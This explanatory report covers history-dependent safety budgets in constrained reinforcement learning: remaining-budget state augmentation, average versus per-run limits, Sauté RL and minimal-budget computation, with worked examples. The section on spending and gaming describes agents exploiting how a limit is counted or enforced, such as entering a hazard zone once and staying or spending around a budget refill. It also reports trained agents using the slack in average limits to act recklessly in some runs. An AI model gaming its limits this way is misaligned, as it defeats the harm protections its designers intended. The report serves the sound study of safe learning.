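# History-dependent safety budgets and the incentives they create for learned agents

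## What a safety budget is and why the agent needs to remember

A safety budget is a cap on the total harm or risk that an artificial agent may accumulate over a stretch of work. A prohibition such as "Never enter the loading bay while people are in it" applies to each action separately. A budget of ten seconds per shift in the occupied bay, however, permits the ninth second and forbids the eleventh, although the bay may look exactly the same at both moments. The limit is history-dependent because whether an action is allowed depends on earlier steps as well as on the present situation. Such limits suit work in which some exposure is unavoidable or worthwhile and the total is what matters. An agent that knows how much of its budget is left can also plan around it, by holding some back or by using it up in the last minutes of the shift. Whoever sets the limit would like to know beforehand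 which of these habits training will produce.

### States, rewards and costs

Most work on such budgets belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state. For a robot, the state might be its position and speed, the action a turn of the wheels, and the reward a point for reaching the door. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the number of steps after which it ends is its *horizon*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected total reward. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward $t$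 steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward $r(s,a)$ and the discount factor. The word "Markov" carries the assumption that matters most for budgets: what happens next depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The state therefore has to contain whatever about the past still makes a difference. If it does, the best expected total reward obtainable from a state, $V(s)$, obeys the Bellman equation:

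$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Nothing in it depends on how the agent reached $s$, so an agent in such a process can forget everything except the current state without doing any worse.

In the constrained version of the process, each step also yields a *safety cost*, a non-negative number for harm or risk, separate from the reward. With horizon $T$ and budget $B$, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the limit as

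$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B,$$

and the agent maximises expected reward among the policies that satisfy it. Here $B$ is the safety budget. Subtracting the safety cost charged so far gives the *remaining budget*, or, in the words of *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), "how many more units of damage the agent can suffer" while still keeping the limit.

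Instead of setting a budget, a designer could subtract the harm from the reward, but someone would then have to choose how heavily to weight the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such a weighted sum needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that any particular limit holds. A designer who can set a limit of ten seconds of exposure per shift may have no idea how many deliveries a second of exposure is worth.

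Some formulations, including the one in *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), discount the safety cost as well as the reward. This is convenient for tasks without an end. But with a safety discount of 0.99, an injury at step 100 uses up little more than a third as much of the budget as the same injury at the start. This alone gives an agent a reason to delay harm. A plain cap on total harm does not discount the safety cost.

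### Two safe paths that cross

When a safety limit is cumulative, an agent can't always choose a safe action from its present state alone. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) illustrates this with a cartoon. A robot has to cross a hazard region to reach a goal, and it incurs safety cost for every unit of time it spends inside. A green path and a blue path both get it across within the budget, and they cross partway. A robot that takes the green path to the crossing and then switches to the blue one exceeds the budget, even though its position at the crossing is the same whichever way it came.

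Suppose the budget is 4. The green path uses 3 before the crossing and 1 after it, the blue path uses 1 before and 3 after, and on each path the half that uses more of the budget is quicker. A robot that arrives on green has 1 left and must take the slow green exit, while one that arrives on blue has 3 left and can take the quick blue exit. The robot's next position still depends only on its present position and its action, but its position doesn't determine which exits it may still take. A policy that reads only the position must treat both arrivals alike. If it always picks the slow exit, it wastes time on runs that had budget to spare. If it always picks the quick one, every run that arrived on green uses 6 in total, which exceeds the budget.

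A third option is to choose between the exits by flipping a coin. Suppose half the runs arrive by each path. The average cost is then 2 before the crossing and 2 after it, for a total of exactly 4, and the robot takes the quick exit as often as it would with a perfect memory. If the limit applies to the average cost, the robot loses nothing by forgetting. But a quarter of its runs have a total cost of 6, so it would break a limit that applies to each run.

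For limits on *expected* cost, Kushwaha and colleagues report Eitan Altman's classic result that memoryless policies suffice, provided they may randomise. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan and Zhu show that this isn't true of limits that must hold at every moment of every run. A policy that doesn't know the cumulative cost must either play too safe or risk a breach, and they prove that the resulting loss of reward can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. At the second step, one action earns 100 and costs 1, while the other earns and costs nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost can safely take the 100 whenever that cost was 0, which is half the time, while an agent that doesn't remember can never take it safely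 and so earns nothing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) uses a similar example to argue that a policy has to choose each action from the state and the remaining budget *together*.

An agent can sometimes count steps instead of tracking its cumulative cost. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) describes a process with two states, ten steps and a budget of 5, in which the best plan is to stay in the costly state for five steps and then leave. According to the paper, an agent that can't see its cumulative cost has to guess when to leave. But an agent that could count steps would also know when to leave, because nothing in the example is random and the step number determines the cost so far. Counting steps is no longer enough when costs are random, or when paths with different costs reach the same state at the same step.

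The time left also matters in its own right, because an agent in a fixed-length episode faces a different problem with three steps to go than with three hundred. In a small grid with two goals in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that can't observe the remaining time always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there before the episode ends, while an agent that can observe it learns to stay put in that case. For tasks with a budget, *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) accordingly adds the remaining budget and number of steps to the state. It adds neither when the permitted cost is zero, because a flat prohibition has no running total to remember.

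### Putting the past into the state

The remedy is called *state augmentation*: the designer adds a summary of the past to the agent's observation, so that the agent again observes enough to choose well. For a budget, the summary can be very short. McMahan and Zhu show that the cumulative cost is all the agent needs from its cost history. The order of the costs and the actions that caused them don't matter. The agent then faces an ordinary decision process whose states are pairs, such as "at the crossing, with 1 left", and the Bellman equation applies to the pairs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the gain as letting the agent reason about safety as a function of both the available budget and the environment.

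The agent has little to learn about the added component, because its next value can be calculated with simple bookkeeping. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) use this in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, for tasks that never end. They add the cumulative violation to the state, and their algorithm has to estimate only how the original environment behaves. The drawback is a larger set of states, which grows from two to twenty in the example from Mhamed and Gu.

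In two small tests, agents that learn, as opposed to ideal ones, did better when they could see their remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues first trained the same algorithm with and without the remaining budget in its observation, on the task of swinging a pendulum upright while avoiding a band of unsafe angles. The agent that saw its budget almost never went over the limit on average cost, while training without the budget had trouble converging. In the second test, which used a stronger algorithm and a robot that must drive around a large hazard, the agent that saw its budget also did better. Each test used only three random seeds or runs, and the pendulum comparison used default settings that tuning might have improved. The limit in both was on *average* cost, where a memoryless policy is in principle good enough, so the benefit must lie largely in the learning. Sootla and colleagues'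 explanation is that costs in these tasks are rare, so an agent without the budget finds out about a violation only after the episode, whereas an agent that sees it knows at every step how close it is to the limit.

The most direct summary is the remaining budget as a number, which can also be given to agents other than robot controllers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes it in the text that a language-model agent reads at each turn, although that budget covers the cost of the agent's actions, not harm. For limits on the order or timing of events, a total doesn't contain enough information. A designer can instead give the agent the current state of an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks events and detects violations, or write the limit as a temporal logic formula and convert it into a monitor or a score.

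### Spending, late spending and gaming

An agent that sees its remaining budget and remaining time has the information it needs to stay within the limit. The same information lets it choose when to use the budget, which raises the suspicion that it will learn bad habits, though much of the behavior that might look suspicious is innocent.

A safety budget permits an agent to cause harm up to a limit. In the theory of constrained processes, each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly the extra reward that one more unit of allowance would bring. Kushwaha and colleagues state the standard result that when this multiplier is positive, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance. An agent that uses its whole allowance to earn more reward is doing what the designer asked for. If the total is too much harm, the designer set the limit too high.

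*Late spending* has a narrower meaning. It is a growing readiness to incur safety cost as the end of the episode nears, with the situation, the opportunity and the remaining budget all held fixed. A chart on which safety cost climbs towards the end doesn't establish late spending, since the hazards may lie close to the goal, or the agent may have more budget left than usual. The test is whether the same agent declines an opportunity early in the episode but accepts it later, in the same situation and with the same budget remaining.

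Even then the behaviour may be rational, because an unspent unit is worth nothing to the agent once the episode is over. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves a related theorem, in which a rational agent with a small enough budget prefers the risky action when it is close enough to the horizon, while long horizons and large budgets favour caution. The budget in that paper is a resource the agent needs to keep going, not an allowance of harm. Whether late spending is bad depends on facts outside the reward. It may be harmless if a unit of harm is equally bad whenever it occurs, but it is a problem if harm does more damage when it is concentrated in time, or if operators sometimes extend a run that the agent took to be nearly over.

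An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *COOL-MC* (2026) examined a trained policy for maintaining a network of bridges with a money budget that reloads every four years. The policy didn't spend more freely in the last year of the cycle, as one that anticipated the reload should. Its probability of ever exhausting the budget was about 4 in 10 million when the reload was imminent, much the same as at the start of a cycle. The paper calls a change of strategy near the end of the time horizon "horizon-gaming", which this report would treat as a question of late spending.

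*Boundary gaming* means exploiting how a limit is counted or enforced in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen at any point in an episode. If the budget counts entries into a hazard zone, an agent can enter once and stay. If the budget refills every hour, an agent can use one allowance just before the hour and another just after, causing twice the permitted hourly harm within a few minutes. An agent can also exploit how the limit is enforced. McMahan and Zhu criticise a family of methods that end the episode when the agent exceeds its budget but let it keep the reward it has collected, which gives it a reason to choose unsafe actions. In all these cases, the agent gains from a gap between the quantity being counted and the harm the designer meant to limit. An agent that uses its ten permitted seconds in the loading bay for deliveries that need them is using the budget normally, because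 it doesn't exploit such a gap.

### The courier

As an example, suppose a courier works a day with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the courier sees how much time a shortcut would save, then either takes it or goes the long way. The time saved is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently in each round. Taking the shortcut earns a reward equal to the time saved and adds one unit of safety cost, however large the saving, because every shortcut runs through the same crowded square. The long way earns no reward and adds no safety cost. The safety budget is a whole number of units, smaller than the number of rounds, and once it is used up the courier may not take any more shortcuts that day.

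The courier knows the rules, the number of rounds left and the remaining budget. The streets don't change and the offers don't improve during the day. So if the courier turns down a saving of 0.6 in the morning but accepts the same saving in the evening with the same budget left, the only possible reason is that fewer rounds remain.

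## Deciding what the limit promises: on average, with high probability or in every run

Once the courier had spent the day's budget, no more shortcuts were allowed that day. A designer could use the same number for a weaker promise, such as a limit on the average over many days, and the courier's best plan would then change. Below, $C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)$ is the total safety cost of one run and $B$ is the safety budget.

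### Four promises

The weakest promise is the limit on expected cost from the previous section, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$. It says nothing about any single run.

A designer who worries about bad runs can limit how often they happen:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > B) \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one run in twenty may exceed the budget. This *chance constraint* restricts the number of bad runs and leaves open how bad they are. A close relative restricts the average cost of the worst runs, a quantity known as conditional value at risk:

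$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big[\,\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big] \le B$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, this is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs. The best $\nu$ is the threshold cost that separates those runs from the rest, and the other term adds their average excess over it. At $\alpha = 0$, the tail contains every run, so the formula gives the average cost.

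A stronger promise covers every run, apart from events of probability zero:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \le B) = 1$$

The strictest one also covers every moment of every run. This is the *anytime constraint* of McMahan and Zhu:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k} c(s_t,a_t) \le B \ \text{ for every } k < T\Big) = 1$$

When costs can't be negative, these last two formulas amount to the same thing. The running total never falls, so a run that exceeds the budget at some step still exceeds it at the end, and a run that ends within the budget was within it all along. They differ only if something can pay cost back. McMahan and Zhu treat fuel as a budget and refuelling as a negative cost. A route that needs 60 litres before the first filling station, and takes on 20 there, ends at a net 40. That fits a 50-litre tank on paper, but the car never reaches the station. Safety costs are non-negative by definition,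 so "per-run limit" can stand for both promises here. (The word "anytime" has another use as well. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it means that the policy satisfies an *average* limit, with a prescribed confidence, at every iteration of training.)

### What an average permits

A limit on the average lets runs that use little of the budget offset runs that far exceed it. With an average limit of 10, an agent complies if half its runs use 0 and half use 20, or if 99 runs in 100 use 0 and the other uses 1,000. A chance constraint that allows at most 5% of runs to exceed 10 rules out the first pattern but permits the second. Applying the limit of 10 to the tail average, taken over the worst 5% of runs, rules out both, since that average is 20 for the first pattern and 200 for the second.

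McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy under a limit that holds on average or with high probability (a chance constraint) can overshoot a per-run budget by any amount. They also point out that, under a chance constraint, a run that has already gone over budget counts as a violation whatever happens next, so the agent has no reason to hold back for the rest of it.

An average limit works well when a unit of harm is equally bad in whichever run it occurs, because then only the total over all runs matters, and the limit controls that total. It would let the courier take four shortcuts on a day of excellent offers and none on a poor day, which saves more time for the same number of trips through the square. It works less well when a single run can cause harm that other runs can't make up for, or when the harm in different runs falls on different people.

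An average limit can also let damage vary widely between runs without increasing the agent's average reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same place, while going right ends the run. Under a per-run limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, for exactly 5 units of damage. Under an average limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy has no memory and goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage also averages 5, but a sixth of its runs end with no damage, about a third go over 5, and about 13% go over 10. Both policies earn the same average reward and satisfy the average limit, so training under that limit doesn't favor the one that always goes left five times.

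Lowering the average limit does not reliably fix this either. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step example from the previous section, an average limit of 1 lets a policy without memory take the 100 half the time, and a quarter of its runs then cost 2. To rule out those runs, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.5, which the random cost of the first step already uses up. The agent could then never take the 100, even after a first step that cost nothing.

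Trained agents do exploit the slack. Sootla and colleagues tested this in *Sauté RL* with a double pendulum, two linked rods that the agent must balance upright. Each step incurs a safety cost if the first rod is between −25 and 75 degrees from vertical, and the cost peaks at 25 degrees. Holding the rod perfectly upright would incur half a unit per step, or 100 over a full episode of 200 steps, and the budget was 40. Two of the methods, a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), trained against an average limit. The Lagrangian method raises or lowers a penalty on safety cost until the average is acceptable, while CPO builds the limit into each update of the policy. Sootla and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and tested the results on 100 runs per seed.

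Both methods met the limit on average by prioritising the task from some starting states and safety from others. Some of their runs looked like those of an agent trained with no limit. The paper's proposed method, which shows the agent its remaining budget and penalises it once the budget is gone, performed best overall. Across six penalty settings on the same task, its mean cost was about 38 and its 95th percentile never reached 39.7.

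The environment was deterministic, so the starting state largely decided which runs were reckless. If the starting states were different warehouses, an agent could satisfy the limit while the workers in one warehouse bore most of the harm.

A second task shows how little an average limit may restrict an agent. A simulated robot had to reach a goal beside an unsafe region, with a budget of 20. The Lagrangian agent's average cost during training was 19.2, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. An agent with no limit did about the same, with an average of 16.2 and the same 52 at the 90th percentile. Sootla and colleagues had set the budget at roughly the unconstrained agent's average cost, so the average limit required almost no change in behaviour. With a tail-average limit, the mean fell to 0.9, although the 99th percentile was still 33. With their own per-run method,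 the mean was 0.2 and the 99th percentile was zero. Rewards differed little, at 2.96 for the Lagrangian agent, 2.90 with the tail-average limit and 2.77 with the per-run method. These figures come from training, when the policies were still changing, so they are weaker evidence than the pendulum tests.

### A plan that stops being optimal on the way

Average limits have a stranger property, which matters to anyone who wants to inspect an agent partway through a run. Haviv published the standard example in 1996, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through it. The limit is that, on average, the agent may spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states. (This is a long-run frequency, but the arithmetic is the same for a total over runs of fixed length.)

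From the start state, the agent has an even chance of entering a region that it can't leave. It earns nothing there and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it arrives at a state $y$, where it makes the only decision in the problem. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays 10 dollars a step. Action $b$ leads to one that pays 20 dollars a step, but where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

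For an agent at the start, the 12.5% limit forbids $b$, because the average would be $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 15\%$. The best permitted plan is to choose $a$. But an agent that *begins* at $y$ under the same limit should choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit and the reward is double. Haviv concluded that constrained problems violate Bellman's principle, the idea that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it reaches.

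Chong and colleagues reply that the plan does remain optimal, provided the limit changes along the way. Let $L$ be the original limit, $p$ the probability of reaching $y$, and $f$ the average frequency of bad states in the runs that go elsewhere. The limit to apply at $y$ is then

$$L_y = \frac{L - (1-p)f}{p} = \frac{0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5} = 0.05.$$

Action $b$ violates a limit of 5%, and $a$ is optimal, as in the original plan. Chong and colleagues prove that this holds for plans that satisfy a standard set of optimality conditions. So the Bellman principle still holds if the agent carries forward what is left of the limit.

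A remaining budget subtracts the harm that this run has done. The correction in Haviv's example is similar, but it subtracts harm from the other branch, which an agent at $y$ will never enter. Two agents in the same state, with equally clean records, can therefore face different limits because of harm in branches that neither of them entered.

The correction can also loosen the limit. Chong and colleagues describe a person who wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average, and who has a small chance of winning a lottery. Suppose the chance is 1%, and that without a win the person lives carefully and is broke 20% of the time. The formula then gives the winner a limit of $(0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2$, or 1,020%. The winner may squander everything, because such a rare case barely changes the average. This is alarming for a safety budget, because an average limit gives the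 least protection in unusual situations, which are often the ones the designer wanted the limit for.

A plan that carries the limit forward is consistent but may not be prudent. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) solve a version of the lottery with a 10% chance of winning and report that the best plan is to save whether the agent wins or loses. But with their numbers, a plan that squanders only after a win has an average risk of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the limit of 0.3, and it scores 14, compared with 12 for their plan.

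Tail averages have a similar problem. Chow and Pavone show that a plan can violate a tail-average limit at the start yet meet it in every state that can follow. For example, suppose the worst half of runs must average no more than a budget of 10 units, and the first step leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, every run uses 10 units. In the other, a quarter of the runs use 20 and the rest use none. The worst half averages 10 in each state, so the plan meets the limit in both. Across all runs, however, the worst half averages 12.5, so the plan violates the limit at the start.

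Limiting the variance can be worse, because the agent may add harm on purpose to make its runs alike. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first step has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the second normally has a cost of 10. If the variance limit is below 25, the optimal policy has to raise the second cost to 20 whenever the first is 0, so that every run totals 20.

Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each run. A policy then satisfies the limit at the start exactly when it satisfies it from every state it can reach, regardless of what happens in other runs. In his example, however, no policy meets this limit, because half the runs land in the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues answer that a limit should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. If the designer excludes the inescapable region from the count, $b$ is the right choice from both starting points.

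This is a sensible rule for judging an agent's decisions. It is less convincing if the budget exists to protect someone from a total dose, because harm the agent couldn't prevent still counts towards the dose. In that case, finding that no policy complies is useful, because the designer learns that more training won't help and that the environment or the budget has to change.

### What a per-run limit costs to compute

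Per-run limits avoid these puzzles, but finding the best policy under them is harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and costs that are known whole numbers. Roughly, a fast method for every such case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, with value as reward and weight as cost, so the best policy is the best packing. A limit on average cost removes the difficulty, because taking an item on a coin flip counts as packing half of it. McMahan and Zhu show that randomising doesn't help under a per-run limit, because for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and whose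 highest possible cost is no greater.

The hardness result matters little for many practical budgets. The time to solve a problem exactly grows in proportion to the number of different running totals the agent could face. If costs are whole units and the budget is 10, there are only eleven permitted totals, from 0 to 10. More generally, if each cost fits in $k$ bits, the number of totals is at most $2^{k+1}$ times the horizon. With finely graded costs, however, the number of totals can double at every step. On random problems of this kind, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

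McMahan and Zhu's approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\epsilon/T$. Over $T$ steps, rounding lowers the total cost by at most $\epsilon$, so the policy collects at least as much reward as the true optimum and exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$. A variant lets the policy exceed the budget by a fixed percentage. With 10% allowed, it solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. These methods run in polynomial time as long as the largest single cost isn't enormous compared with both the size of the problem and the budget.

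A designer who can't accept any violation of the budget can run the same method with a slightly smaller one. The policy then stays within the real budget, but the guarantee on reward is weaker, because even a small cut to the budget can sharply reduce the best achievable reward. If the one valuable action uses exactly 10 units, an agent with a budget of 9.9 can't take it. In McMahan and Zhu's small random tests, the strict version still earned the optimal reward in nearly every trial. The possible drop matters, though, when someone trims a per-run budget as a safety margin.

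The problem is harder still with several budgets, such as one for people and one for property. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more, finding *any* policy that respects them all is NP-hard. Their proof relies on a problem in which every action uses up some of one budget or the other. Where a harmless action is always available, an agent can stay within every budget by taking only that action, although that policy may be useless. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a later paper (McMahan, 2024), gives a method that computes nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time for a broad class of limits, including average, almost-sure and anytime ones.

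The exact guarantee assumes that the planner knows every cost an action could incur, including the rare ones. McMahan and Zhu's methods can also learn from experience, but they list as an open problem how to learn such a policy without breaching the limit during learning. The proof doesn't cover a neural network trained under a per-run limit, and no finite number of test runs can establish that the network will stay within the limit with a probability of exactly one.

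## Encoding the limit as a remaining-budget number

Most learning algorithms maximise a single total and aren't built to handle a separate limit. A designer who wants to train an agent under a per-run budget can build the limit into the environment and leave the algorithm unchanged. Sootla and colleagues do this in *Sauté RL* (from "safety augmented") with code that sits between the agent and the environment. The code appends the remaining budget to each observation as an extra number and changes the reward once that number falls below zero.

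### From a limit to an ordinary decision process

Suppose the limit discounts safety costs, so that a cost at step $t$ counts $\gamma_c^t$ times its size, where $\gamma_c$ is the safety discount factor. With a safety budget $B$, the amount left after $t$ steps is

$$w_t = B - \sum_{m=0}^{t-1} \gamma_c^m\, c(s_m,a_m).$$

This number is awkward to put into the state, because updating it requires a clock: the next cost counts $\gamma_c^t$ times its size, which depends on $t$. Sootla and colleagues therefore track $z_t = w_t/\gamma_c^t$, which follows the same rule at every step:

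$$z_0 = B, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

The number $z_t$ starts at the budget $B$, and each step subtracts the cost and then divides by the discount factor $\gamma_c$. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, so $z_t$ is negative exactly when the run has exceeded its budget. With $B = 10$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a first step with a cost of 2 leaves $8/0.99 \approx 8.08$, and a harmless second step raises this to about 8.16. The number grows while the agent does no harm, which is how discounting makes later harm count less. With $\gamma_c = 1$, the value in all of the paper's experiments with this method, each step only subtracts the cost.

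The other change is to the objective. Sootla and colleagues write the task as a cost to minimise, but in terms of reward their rule is

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. Once the remaining budget has fallen below zero it stays there, so the agent receives the penalty at every later step of the run.

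The altered problem contains no separate constraint. Sootla and colleagues ran five learning algorithms on it, including two that learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Their only practical adjustment was to divide the remaining budget by $B$, so that it starts at 1.

### What the theorems cover

In a deterministic environment with an infinite penalty, the new problem and the original constrained problem have the same optimal policies. For random environments, Sootla and colleagues prove three further results. With any finite penalty, the optimal value satisfies a Bellman equation over pairs of state and remaining budget, and an optimal policy needs to know only those two things. As the penalty grows, the optimal value converges to that of the problem with an infinite penalty. And if that last problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected task cost, the same policy is optimal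 under the per-run limit. (Its expected cost could not be finite if it had any chance of exceeding the budget.)

The Bellman equation and the convergence depend on three assumptions. The altered task cost must be bounded, non-negative and lower semi-continuous, which roughly means it takes the lower value wherever it jumps. The set of actions must be compact, like the steering angles between two fixed stops. Finally, a small change in the state, the remaining budget or the action must only slightly change the distribution of what comes next.

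The continuity assumption rules out a common kind of safety cost, although Sootla and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The next state includes the next remaining budget, so the safety cost has to vary continuously. The cost in their pendulum tasks meets this requirement because it rises from zero at the edge of the unsafe band. But some of their robot tasks use a hazard zone where the cost is one unit per step inside and zero outside, so it jumps at the boundary. This problem does not arise when there are finitely many states and actions.

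A large finite penalty also differs from an infinite one because an optimal agent will still exceed its budget if the expected gain is big enough. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings even a large finite penalty may approximate the per-run limit badly. According to the paper's appendix, the Bellman equation may fail for the infinite penalty without further assumptions.

The theorems describe optimal policies, which a trained network only approximates. In the pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, no test run exceeded the limit under any of the three model-free algorithms. In a harder task, where a simulated robot observed 46 numbers, a few runs exceeded it.

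### The smallest budget that is still enough

An agent with budget remaining may still be unable to stay within the limit. If it has one unit left and every possible path uses at least two, a violation is already unavoidable, even though the agent hasn't been penalized yet. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* therefore computes the smallest budget that lets an agent take a given action in a given state and still be certain of staying within the limit.

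The paper assumes that each step causes either no damage or one unit. Let $k_*(s,a)$ be the minimal budget for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d(s,a,s')$ be 1 if the move to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Then

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big].$$

The maximum accounts for the worst thing the environment can do, and the minimum accounts for the agent's ability to respond with its safest action. A policy that depends on the state and the remaining budget stays within the limit in every run exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds what is left.

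For example, suppose a robot has to cross a yard. Going around earns nothing and causes no damage. Taking a ramp earns 10 and is harmless nine times in ten. Otherwise the robot takes one unit of damage and lands on a patch of ice. Crawling off the ice causes one more unit of damage. Sliding off also causes one more unit, but it earns another 4 and leaves the robot on a ledge. Climbing down from the ledge causes another unit of damage.

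To find the minimal budgets, the algorithm starts with zero everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly until nothing changes:

| Place and action | Worst outcome of the step | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard: go round | no damage, finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yard: take the ramp | one unit, then the ice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ice: crawl | one unit, finished | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
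| Ice: slide | one unit, then the ledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ledge: climb down | one unit, finished | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 0 or 1, the robot has to go round. With 2, it may take the ramp, but if it slips, it has 1 left and must crawl across the ice. With 3, the same slip would leave it 2, so it could slide. The robot's options on the ice therefore depend on its remaining budget.

The best expected rewards for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 10 and 10.4. The *value of a unit of budget* is the future reward that an optimal agent loses by having one unit less. The first unit is worth nothing, the second is worth 10 and the third is worth 0.4, so changing the budget by one unit can make a large difference or none. The robot needs a budget of 2 to take the ramp but uses none of it in nine runs out of ten, so an unused budget does not by itself show that an agent is too timid.

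The example also shows that a finite penalty may not deter the robot from risking an overrun. With a budget of 1, a penalty totalling 50 for an overrun would subtract only 5 on average from the robot's reward, so it would still take the ramp to gain the 10.

Starting from zero matters because the equation has many solutions, and adding the same whole number to every entry of one gives another. The paper proves that the iteration from zero converges to the correct solution.

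The minimal budget depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are. If the ramp were slippery once in a million crossings, its minimal budget would still be 2. This makes the method strict, but it also makes the minimal budget cheap to learn. An algorithm that can sample any action in any state needs only to see each possible outcome once. If no possible outcome has a probability below $\mu$, then

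$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each action in each state are enough to see them all with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 1,430 samples per action and state, or some 570,000 altogether.

The method is weakest when a dangerous outcome is rarer than the designer assumed, because the samples may miss it. Missing an outcome can only lower the estimated minimal budget, so the error is always on the unsafe side. Sampling every action in every state also requires either a simulator or accepting real damage.

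A single number per action is useful because it removes a drawback of an earlier method by the same group. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) turned a budget of several units of damage into a flat prohibition. It added the remaining budget to the state and counted as damage only a step that takes the budget below zero. The agent must then cause no damage of this new kind, and existing theory guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget. But the algorithm had to learn which actions were safe separately for every level of the budget. The minimal budget replaces that list with one threshold per action.

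Castellano and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn what is safe before learning the task. A simulated robot had to steer round an obstacle without touching it, so its budget was zero. One agent first learned which actions would lead to a collision and then avoided them. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent reached it in 49 after 50,000 episodes of training. But the first agent had already spent two million episodes learning about collisions, so we can conclude little about which approach needs less training overall.

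### When the limit is an average

Subtracting each cost as it occurs works for a per-run limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* points out that it doesn't work for a limit on expected cost unless the environment is deterministic. As in Haviv's example, the limit to carry forward also depends on branches that the run didn't enter. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to 8 units of unavoidable cost or to none. Its expected cost is 4, so a limit of 5 permits it, but subtraction would leave an agent in the bad branch with 5 units when it needs 8.

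In random environments, *Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore tracks the lowest expected future cost that the agent can still achieve, and permits an action only if that cost fits within the current allowance. This quantity corresponds to the minimal budget, but it uses an expected cost instead of the worst case and allows for graded costs.

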